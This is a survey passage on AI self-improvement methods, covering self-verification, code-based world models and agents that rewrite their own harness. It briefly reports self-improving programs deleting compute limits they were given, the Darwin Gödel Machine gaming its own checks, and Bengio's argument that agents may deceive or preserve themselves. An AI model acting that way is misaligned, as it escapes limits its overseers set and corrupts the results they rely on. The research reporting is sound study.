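Self-improvement has something to draw on if a model can recognise good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, the model accepts or rejects each of its own answers, and

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

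Suppose the sales assistant gets 25 of 100 attempts right, then accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It accepts 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 40% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 25% of all attempts, a gap of 15 points. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, no matter how strict it was.

It's a mistake to compare how often a model judges correctly with how often it answers correctly, because when most answers are wrong, a useless judge that rejects everything is usually right. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on a sentence-writing task in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*. Their smallest model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged its sentences correctly 42% of the time. They took this as evidence that evaluation is easier than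 writing, although a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73% of the time.

Song, Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and found that the gap depends heavily on the task. On trivia, the gap stayed below one point for all four sizes of the Qwen-2 model, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. A model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, only 8.8% of the largest model's answers were right, but its gap was 17 points, so about a quarter of the answers it accepted were right.

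The smaller models had almost no gap on sudoku, although a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. Checking still takes some reasoning, and the models had probably seen far fewer checked sudokus than checked maths problems in training. On maths, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power used in pretraining. But for a given checker, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers got better, because its mistakes became harder to spot.

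### Tests on newer models

Recent models correct their own answers better than those of 2023, but mostly where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers without feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model chooses true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. It can check a solution by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Gains on open-ended problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard ranged from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.7 for DeepSeek V3.1.

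On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Haiku's score rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, and it seems to have mostly answered afresh. It kept less than a quarter of its original correct answers, and about four-fifths of its final correct answers were to questions it had first got wrong. A second attempt from scratch might have done just as well, but Stav and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

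*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied the feedback models received on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, maths and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria, and 34 models had five turns to satisfy it. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL to reason at length, lost 0.1. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told after each turn which criteria it had missed, it gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. This feedback came from the checklist used for scoring, so it often revealed what the answer had to contain. Claude's gain is therefore better evidence that models can follow corrections than that they can solve the problems.

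The 2023 finding therefore still holds, but more narrowly. Reviewing their own work seldom makes newer models' answers much worse, but large gains still depend on answers the models can check. Even those gains may come partly from a verifier used in training, since developers train reasoning models with RL on problems that have answer keys. Models released since these two studies may also be better at evaluating their own work.

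### Repeated sampling at equal cost

Self-correction also uses extra tokens, which could be used for more attempts instead. A simple alternative is self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

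Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token, including those spent on criticism. He tested Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. In 36 comparisons using equal numbers of tokens, no method reliably beat voting. In ten of them, the method did reliably worse than voting, though only two of these results held up after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. With the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting. Ordinary Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the model judged all its answers correct.

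In one test, Mirzaei selected a final answer from the same eight answers either by letting the model pick the best or by taking the most common. With the smallest model, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks. With the largest, it scored only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences that could be due to chance. Letting the model pick may therefore work better than taking the most common answer in stronger models, which this experiment didn't include.

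Voting works when wrong answers differ. It would fail on the March revenue question, where six of the eight attempts made the same mistake about refunds. A model that noticed the "refunded" labels could get that question right when the vote would not. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, so it can't be used for essays and most dialogue. In a comparison on open-ended tasks by Madaan and colleagues, people preferred Self-Refine's output to all four of ChatGPT's separate attempts.

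Revision is also more competitive when the system stops at the right point. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide whether to continue, and needed between a quarter and half as much compute as voting on competition maths. However, the voting method used its full budget even on easy questions, so part of the saving came from stopping early. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) revises a solution until revision stops helping, then uses the remaining budget for a new attempt.

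### Learning from self-assigned scores

A model can also learn from its own scores without writing any criticism. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, in-context RL prompting, which leaves the model's weights fixed. After each attempt, the system adds the attempt and its scores to the context. It then gives the model the whole history, with an instruction either to try something different or to build on the highest-scoring attempts.

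One experiment used the Game of 24, in which the model has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 played the game and, with a different prompt, scored each of its own steps from 0 (24 is out of reach) to 3 (certain to succeed). If it starts with 8 + 8 = 16, for example, the remaining numbers 4, 7 and 16 can't make 24, so that step should score 0, and the next attempt can then avoid it.

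After 50 attempts per problem, the method had solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% for independent attempts, 47% for Self-Refine and 44% for Reflexion. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so they don't measure how often the model would have chosen the right answer without a checker. The scores did help the model find solutions, since it solved significantly fewer problems when the researchers removed them and only asked for a different answer each time.

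The method also did well at creative writing, where GPT-4.1 scored its own stories for coherence. A separate automated judge preferred these stories to Self-Refine's 86% of the time and to Reflexion's 59%. But each new prompt includes all the earlier attempts, so 50 attempts with this method take more compute than 50 independent ones.

### Gradient training on a model's own verdicts

Gradient training also needs a useful source of feedback. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) considers using the majority answer as a training signal when there is no answer key. On the March revenue question, this would reward the six attempts that wrongly included refunds. GRPO would give each of them an advantage of +0.58 and each of the two correct attempts −1.73, which would make the model more likely to repeat the mistake. With an answer key, the signs would be reversed.

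Self-judged rewards can still help when the judgements are right often enough. Pang and colleagues had a frozen copy of a small model judge the model's answers, then used those judgements as rewards to train the model with RL. The model's accuracy on 12 sets of reasoning problems rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process on Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights, updating them either with RL or by fine-tuning on the answers the models had accepted. On GSM8K, the gap between checking and producing answers shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models stopped improving about as quickly as smaller ones. The 7-billion-weight model became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts but less likely when given many. This may be because it couldn't recognise correct answers it rarely produced, so training on its own verdicts made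 them even rarer.

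## Experiments in which the system writes its model of the world as a program

A system that learns to predict what will happen next doesn't need an answer key or its own judgment to check its predictions, because it can compare them with what happens after every action. Most of the lessons in the trials so far were advice about how to act. A world model written as code instead contains claims about how an environment works, which a computer can check against recorded experience.

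In this approach, the language model only writes the program, and running the program produces the predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes this from asking a language model to predict the result of each action itself. *Code World Model* (2026) also distinguishes such programs from a FAIR model that learned to simulate code by training on records of running programs, and so holds its knowledge in its weights.

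The usual loop has four steps:

1. The system acts and records each transition: the state before, the action and the state after.
2. A language model writes a program that predicts the next state from the current state and the action.
3. The computer runs the program on every recorded transition. The language model sees the wrong predictions and edits the code, until everything matches or the budget runs out.
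4. A planner, which is an ordinary search algorithm, tries out sequences of actions inside the program and picks one that reaches the goal. If the real world then departs from the prediction, the system returns to step 3.

### One surprising move

Suppose a robot moves along a row of eight squares. In each of four rounds it starts on square 1, steps right and ends up on square 7, while a box stands on square 4. The language model infers that square 2 contains a portal:

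```
def next_square(robot, move, box):
    target = robot + move
    if target == 2:
        target = 7
    return target
```

In the fifth round the box stands on square 7. The robot steps right and stays on square 2. If the world has no randomness, this single observation refutes the rule, however often it worked before. The language model gets the failed prediction and changes one line:

```
    if target == 2 and box != 7:
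```

The program now matches all five rounds, and the planner can immediately take into account that a box on square 7 blocks the portal.

The program must change to match the observation, but the condition `box == 4` would fit the record as well as this edit does. A language model will probably choose the blocked exit because portals in games tend to work that way. The two versions predict different results when the box is on square 5, so one more round could rule one of them out.

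Suppose a neural network has learned from many such rounds to give a 98% chance to landing on square 7 and 2% to staying on square 2. For simplicity, assume a gradient step adjusts the network's scores for the two outcomes directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. The score for staying rises by 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the other score falls by the same amount. This raises the predicted chance of staying from 2% to 2.4%. It would take 25 steps on this observation to make staying the more likely outcome. In a real network, those steps would also change weights that affect other predictions, so the network might start to predict that the portal fails when the box is on square 4.

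Small gradient steps are safer when an observation is wrong. A faulty sensor reading would barely change the network's weights, but the program would have to include a false exception to account for it.

### WorldCoder against deep reinforcement learning

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) ran this loop with GPT-4. Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Given only the goal "win the game", WorldCoder built a model of the game over its first 50 actions, and the same code worked on levels with more boxes. Deep RL, which trains a neural network from scratch, needed more than a million actions to learn levels with two boxes.

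Much of this gap probably comes from prior knowledge. Tang and colleagues say that GPT-4 had almost surely learned about Sokoban in training, while the deep RL systems started with nothing. But knowing about the game wasn't enough to play it well, since GPT-4 solved only about 15% of basic levels when it reasoned step by step and chose the moves itself. Tang and colleagues also added portals, a feature ordinary Sokoban doesn't have, and made them stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder learned this rule and used the portals to finish levels faster. RL on a pretrained language model would have been a closer comparison, because both sides would have started with similar knowledge.

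WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens, or $15, to learn Sokoban. After that it needed no more calls to GPT-4, because the planner chose every move.

A program can fit all the past observations and still imply that the goal is unreachable, which leaves the planner with nothing to try. WorldCoder therefore also requires that some sequence of actions in the program earn a reward. Suppose the agent has to open a door with a key it has never found. The program may falsely predict a reward for touching the key, which leads the agent to it. On Minigrid, a set of small grid games, WorldCoder could solve the harder games from scratch only with this requirement.

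Tang and colleagues proved that such an agent reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1) actions

where D is the length of the longest route the agent could need between two situations, if it always takes the shortest one. K limits the number of surprises. It is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one could still contradict a program that explained all the others. With D = 7 and K = 3, the agent needs at most 28 actions, because each failed plan costs at most seven actions and produces a new surprise. The proof assumes a perfect planner, a language model that always finds a fitting program, and true rules that are among the programs it could write.

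### Written rules and hidden cards

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and recordings of five matches, and asked it to write a program that models the game. Every recorded move became a set of unit tests for the program. A tree search then used the finished program to run 1,000 simulations before each move. The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves itself, with the same rules and recordings.

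The program-based player beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, including three of the four invented for the study. In the five games without hidden information, it did about as well as a search that used the game's real code, so the programs must have been nearly correct. However, Gemini was given the rules, so writing the programs was closer to translating the rules than to discovering them.

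Hidden cards make checking harder, because a player can't compare a prediction with a card that nobody reveals. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write another function that guesses a full history of the game, including the hidden deals. The computer plays this history through the program and checks that it reproduces what the player saw, which is a weaker test than comparing predictions with the actual cards. In a bargaining game, the functions passed every test on the recordings but only 67% of the tests on new games.

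The method failed on gin rummy even when the recordings showed all the cards. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still passed only about four-fifths of its tests. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which has several stages with rules that depend on each other. The program-based player still beat Gemini, but they attribute this to Gemini's poor play.

### Worlds with randomness

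If a portal fails at random one time in ten, the record will sooner or later contradict any program that predicts a single outcome. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, handle this by combining hundreds of small programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a skull. The system turns their predictions into probabilities and multiplies them:

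P(outcome) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i assigns to the outcome, and θᵢ is its weight. Suppose one program assigns a 90% chance to the robot landing on square 7, and a second assigns 20%. With both weights at 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for landing and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for staying, so the combined chance of landing is 69%. Lowering the second program's weight to 0.5 raises this to 82%, and lowering it to zero leaves the first program's 90%.

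A gradient-based optimiser sets these weights, and the system deletes programs whose weights end up very low. PoE-World therefore uses both kinds of learning. The language model proposes rules that people can read, and gradient steps determine how much each rule counts.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari video games. The system started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, then took at most 3,000 actions of its own. On Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, it scored −12.3. PPO, a standard RL method, scored −21.0 after 100,000 steps and 17.0 after 20 million. On Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World collected the first key, which PPO did not do in 20 million steps. However, PPO had no demonstration, and PoE-World's planner succeeded in only five of nine tries.

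PoE-World's finished model of Montezuma's Revenge had over 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100 and predicted that the player could fly. Neural world models make such mistakes too. One called Diamond sometimes predicted that a player could walk through walls, even after training on almost 100 hours of observations. But a neural network can learn from raw images, while PoE-World needed software that converted each frame into a list of objects. The researchers had to repair that software by hand for both games.

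*One Life to Learn* (2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which an agent has a single episode to work out the laws of a random environment, with no rewards or goals to guide it.

### Programs that pass every check and still lose

A program can match every past observation and still be wrong about new situations. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small board game with a tiebreak based on the players' material. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule could pass a check on random games with 100% accuracy, and it was right about more than 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet the planner using it won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules.

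Aguilar Martín expresses the expected harm as

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)^N

where r is the share of random games in which the rule matters and N is the number of games in the check. The last factor is the chance that the check misses the rule entirely. With r at 2.5%, five random games would miss it 88% of the time, and 100 games would miss it 8% of the time.

GPT-5-series models coded the rules they had been told but never inferred the missing tiebreak rule, even when given more examples, including ones chosen to show it. WorldCoder did infer that boxes block portals, perhaps because a blocked portal shows up in a single move, while a tiebreak depends on a count at the end of the game.

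Changing which games went into the check helped more. In another game, one with hidden information that Aguilar Martín built by hand, a faulty program passed a check on 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of those 2,000 games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault.

### Whether a strong agent needs the program

When several programs fit the observations, a system can also prefer the simplest. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built this preference into an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The agent has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. A controller repeatedly prompted the agent to replace special cases in its code with general rules. Another program replayed all earlier attempts and required the agent's code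 to predict every frame exactly. With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58% on average, while frontier systems had scored below 1% in March 2026. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes failed because it settled on a wrong model too early and refined it instead of considering others.

A follow-up study, Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), tested these parts separately. One version of the agent kept only written notes on how the game worked. The others also had to maintain a program, then to simplify it, then to check it by replay. These are their average scores on the same 25 games:

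| Model and reasoning effort | Notes only | Program | With simplification | With simplification and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Writing a program without replay checks gave no consistent benefit, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with replay always scored highest, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as notes alone. It also came with templates and testing tools that the others lacked, so replay may not explain the whole improvement. Each agent played each game only once, and a single game can move an average by up to four points, which is more than some of the gaps in the table.

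The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, finished all 183 levels with notes alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with replay scored 98.8, compared with 96.0 for notes alone, but cost more than three times as much. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so it may have seen them in training. All the agents could also run short scripts at any time. Still, the results suggest that stronger models depend less on a permanent program to play well. The better reason to require one may be that people can run it and see where it fails.

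### Elicit's models of evidence

Most real subjects don't have rules as compact as a game's. WorldCoder only works on worlds that can be described as a list of separate objects, and nobody can write a short program that predicts how a particular tumour will respond to a drug. Elicit is working on subjects like this. In 2023, before Stuhlmüller's essay, Elicit was aiming for reasoning that users could audit, and argued that the reasoning shown to users must be the reasoning that produced the answer.

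In his 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Stuhlmüller describes a literature search he ran for a friend with cancer, which left about 5,000 papers after filtering. He doubts that a language model could reason coherently about all of them in one context. Elicit is therefore studying how a model could build a lasting representation of the evidence and update it as papers come in. He wants this representation to predict what will happen to a patient, what a particular treatment would change, and what would have happened under a different one. It would take different forms for different subjects, such as a chain of causes for how an antibody works or a spreadsheet for a company's revenue. The hard part is keeping these representations consistent with each other.

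Stuhlmüller calls this ongoing research and says he doesn't want to claim that Elicit has solved the problem. Elicit's agents already run their research plans as code, but its world models are still an aim, so they don't yet show that the approach works. Consistency is also a weaker check than replay, because beliefs can agree with each other and all be wrong. A game shows the result of a move at once, while a clinical trial takes years, and nobody ever observes how the same patient would have fared on the other drug. One possible test is to hide the most recent trials and see whether the world model predicts their results better than the same language model does from the papers alone.

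### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to separate prediction from action to make AI safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that assesses what other AI agents are about to do.

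WorldCoder's code has a similar division. The function that predicts the next state contains no goal, so a person could use it to answer questions without connecting it to a planner. But the language model that writes the function is part of an agent, and the complete system acts on the function's predictions.

Scientist AI would also depend much more on gradient training, because gradient-trained neural networks would generate its theories and estimate how probable they are. People might be able to read a theory, but the judgement that it is, say, 90% likely would come from the networks' weights. People can at least run a program like WorldCoder's on every past observation and count its errors.

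## Repeated tests of agents that rewrite their own software

An AI agent is partly a program, called a harness, that determines which tools the language model can call, how much of their output it sees and when it stops. In harness evolution, a form of deliberate learning, the agent rewrites this program while the model's weights stay fixed. In each round, a model reads records of past attempts, edits the harness and tests the new version on a set of tasks. Many of these systems also archive earlier versions so they can return to a promising one.

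Lenat stopped letting EURISKO revise its control code because every attempt caused bugs. Language models can now make such revisions well enough to raise benchmark scores. But when researchers ran the evolved agents repeatedly, or gave the unevolved ones the same budget, they found that much of the improvement was less reliable than it first appeared.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can take its own code as input. All it needs is a score for improvers:

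score of an improver = average score of the task programs after it has improved them

In every round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this score, and the new version does the rewriting in the next round.

The main task was to find a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten bits, labelled by whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions was odd, and some of the labels were wrong. The average result rose over the rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model. One of GPT-4's better improvers also beat the original improver on five other problems without further changes. It scored 75.1% on a version of SAT, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on an assignment problem.

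Zelikman and colleagues don't call this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also had a problem similar to one Lenat had, because later versions of the improver deleted the limits on computing time that they had written into its prompt. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code that the improver was rewriting.

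### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system started from one coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. It then repeated these steps:

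1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a model read the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The system chooses parents at random, in proportion to a weight:

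weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely built on. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
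| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 11% |

A has the best score, but the system has already tried four changes to it, so it is more likely to pick B next. Even C has a reasonable chance. Giving lower-scoring agents a chance matters because a useful change can lower the score at first. On the way to its best agent, the system twice went through a version that scored lower than its parent.

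After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
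| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always builds on the newest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. However, the full system's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each and might have improved more with an equal budget.

The scores also come partly from the tasks that guided the search. The Polyglot figure of 38.0% is for 50 such tasks. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. On SWE-bench, the model that proposed improvements had access to the benchmark's private tests, though Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found none that targeted particular tests. The system's developers also reported that it sometimes gamed its own checks.

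Some changes were better tools, such as an editor that could show a few lines or replace one phrase. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best result, which raises the score by doing more work on each task. How well the changes carried over to other models varied a lot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. After the same swap, the Polyglot agent scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the first agent, so almost all the benefit was gone.

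### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the prompt that asks for improvements, which its developers wrote for coding agents. It also relies on the overlap between its tasks and self-improvement. An agent that gets better at coding tasks will probably get better at editing its own code, but learning to write better poems would not help an agent do that.

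Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits in one program, and let the system rewrite both. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. They ran each method five times and compared the medians. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. The 0% is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompts the researchers had rewritten for the task reached 59%, but the difference between the two systems wasn't statistically significant.

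To test whether the system had become better at improving agents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved its editing part to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They kept the editing part fixed and gave it 50 rounds to improve a basic grader. The grader reached 62% accuracy, while the original editing part usually made no progress, with a median of 0%. When they moved only the part that does the task, the median was 10%.

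During the earlier runs, the editing part had written itself a score tracker and a memory. The notes it kept are lessons about how to improve an agent, and anyone can read them. According to one, version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine the two.

But the basic grader also started with the wrong output format, so an editor that had learned to fix this would have had a large early advantage. When the system could revise its editing part as it went, it reached 61% after 200 rounds even when it started from the original agent, compared with 64% from the transferred ones. That difference was also not significant. Past experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

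### Eight passes over every task

Most reports on harness evolution give one score before and one after. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every original and evolved agent eight times on each task, all using GPT-5.4. The tasks came from τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer-service problems, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 problems to solve at the command line.

*Beneath the Surface* compared four methods: AHE, a version of HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA. AHE writes a debugging report on each task, then makes one change and predicts its effects. A-Evolve turns experience into reusable guidance and keeps a change only if the validation score rises. In these tests, GEPA could revise the harness as well as the prompt. The paper classes AHE and HyperAgents as centred on implementation, and A-Evolve and GEPA as centred on reflection, although all four read transcripts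 and can edit code.

Each method worked on two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. It could edit all of MiniSWE's source code but only the outer layer of Codex, meaning the prompts, skills, settings and launch code. Across two benchmarks, this produced sixteen evolved agents.

Two measures summarise the eight passes:

Avg@8 = successful attempts / all attempts

Pass@8 = tasks solved at least once / all tasks

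Suppose the original agent attempts two tasks eight times each, solving the first every time and the second never. Its Avg@8 and Pass@8 are both 50%. An evolved agent that solves the first task five times and the second once can solve more tasks, but less reliably, so its Pass@8 is 100% and its Avg@8 is 6/16, or 37.5%. If it instead solved the second task every time and the first never, both measures would still be 50%, even though the agent had lost everything it could do before.

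These are the changes in Avg@8, in percentage points:

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 27.4 | 30.3 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| AHE | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| GEPA | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |

Average reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and fell in the other five. Many of the changes are small compared with random variation. An agent's score typically varied by two to five points from one pass to the next, which gives the difference between two eight-pass averages a standard error of one to two points. Only five changes are clearly more than twice their standard error, and all five are gains from AHE or HyperAgents. The study ran each method only once per harness and benchmark, so the eight passes measure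 how reliable the finished agents are, but not how reliably a method produces a good agent.

### Tasks lost and costs added

All sixteen evolved agents failed every pass on at least two tasks that the original had solved at least once. HyperAgents on MiniSWE raised reliability in banking by 5.2 points but lost ten tasks while gaining thirteen.

Some of this turnover would occur even if the agent had not changed. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight passes about 57% of the time, so two sets of eight passes by the same agent would often give different results. But some of the shifts are too large to be explained by chance. On a Terminal-Bench task that involves recovering a damaged database, the original Codex agent never succeeded because it lost a log file while inspecting the data. GEPA's version made a copy first and succeeded seven times. On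 a graphics task, the same GEPA agent dropped from six successes to one. In the failed attempt that the researchers examined, it submitted a program that depended on a file missing from the test environment.

Eight of the eleven agents with better reliability also cost more per attempt. HyperAgents on Codex raised reliability on Terminal-Bench by 2.7 points, but each attempt cost 25% more and Pass@8 fell by 3.4 points. The improvement can still be worth paying for. In banking, AHE's version of MiniSWE cost 14% more per attempt but solved more tasks in four passes than the original did in eight. The three agents that became both cheaper and more reliable were all versions of MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench. Each evolution run cost between about $720 and $2,400.

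### Held-out tasks and conflicting changes

*Beneath the Surface* also divided each benchmark into training, validation and held-out tasks, and reported how much each group contributed to the overall change. Dividing each contribution by the group's share of the benchmark gives the change within that group. The largest overall gain, HyperAgents' 6.6 points in banking, works out to about 8 points on the training tasks, 9 on the validation tasks and 2 on the held-out tasks.

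Reliability on held-out tasks improved in ten of the sixteen cases, including seven of the eight that used AHE or HyperAgents. With the reflection-centred methods, A-Evolve and GEPA, reliability improved in three of four cases on MiniSWE but declined in all four on Codex, where the methods could edit only the outer layer. The declines were about two points or less in banking and about four to seven points on Terminal-Bench, which had only 20 held-out tasks.

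One possible reason is that extra advice interferes with a harness that its developers have already tuned. When the researchers gave the original agents a generic reminder to check their tools and verify their results, MiniSWE's scores barely changed, but Codex fell from 69.9% to 65.7% on Terminal-Bench. Specific changes were much more useful. The researchers took sixteen groups of changes from the evolved agents and added each to the original agent on its own, and fifteen of them beat the generic reminder.

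Changes that help separately can also interfere with each other. In banking, HyperAgents had given MiniSWE new tools and a new strategy prompt. The tools alone raised the score by 7.0 points and the prompt alone by 4.6, but together they raised it by only 5.2. The researchers could discover this because the changes were separate pieces of text and code, whereas the effects of thousands of gradient steps are harder to separate.

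The best agent is also not always the best one to build on. For each combination of benchmark and harness, the researchers had the same procedure revise all four evolved agents three times each. The agent with the highest held-out score did not gain the most from revision in any of the four groups. Three revisions per agent is a small sample, but the result casts some doubt on selection rules that rely on an agent's own score, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead bases selection on a version's whole line of descendants.

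The researchers used their findings to revise A-Evolve into AGE, which breaks ties in favour of agents that have lost fewer tasks and instructs the model to preserve behaviour that already works. AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings, with gains of 3.5 to 7.9 points, but still lost between one and five tasks in each. The researchers designed it after studying the same two benchmarks, so it needs testing on others.

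### The same budget spent on more attempts

Attempts used to evolve a harness could be used to solve the tasks instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. Every method had a budget of five rounds or attempts per task. The evolution method was AHE, without the component that looks up harnesses from elsewhere. The table gives average success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agent had no access to the tests and had to choose one answer. In the second, it received test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

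| Method | No tests, one answer | With tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Revising the solution repeatedly | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Evolving a shared harness came last in both columns. Without tests, it did slightly worse than a single attempt, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. This fits the earlier experiments in which models had only their own judgement to learn from. With tests, the success rate of individual attempts rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so most of the improvement to 79.0% came from having five attempts.

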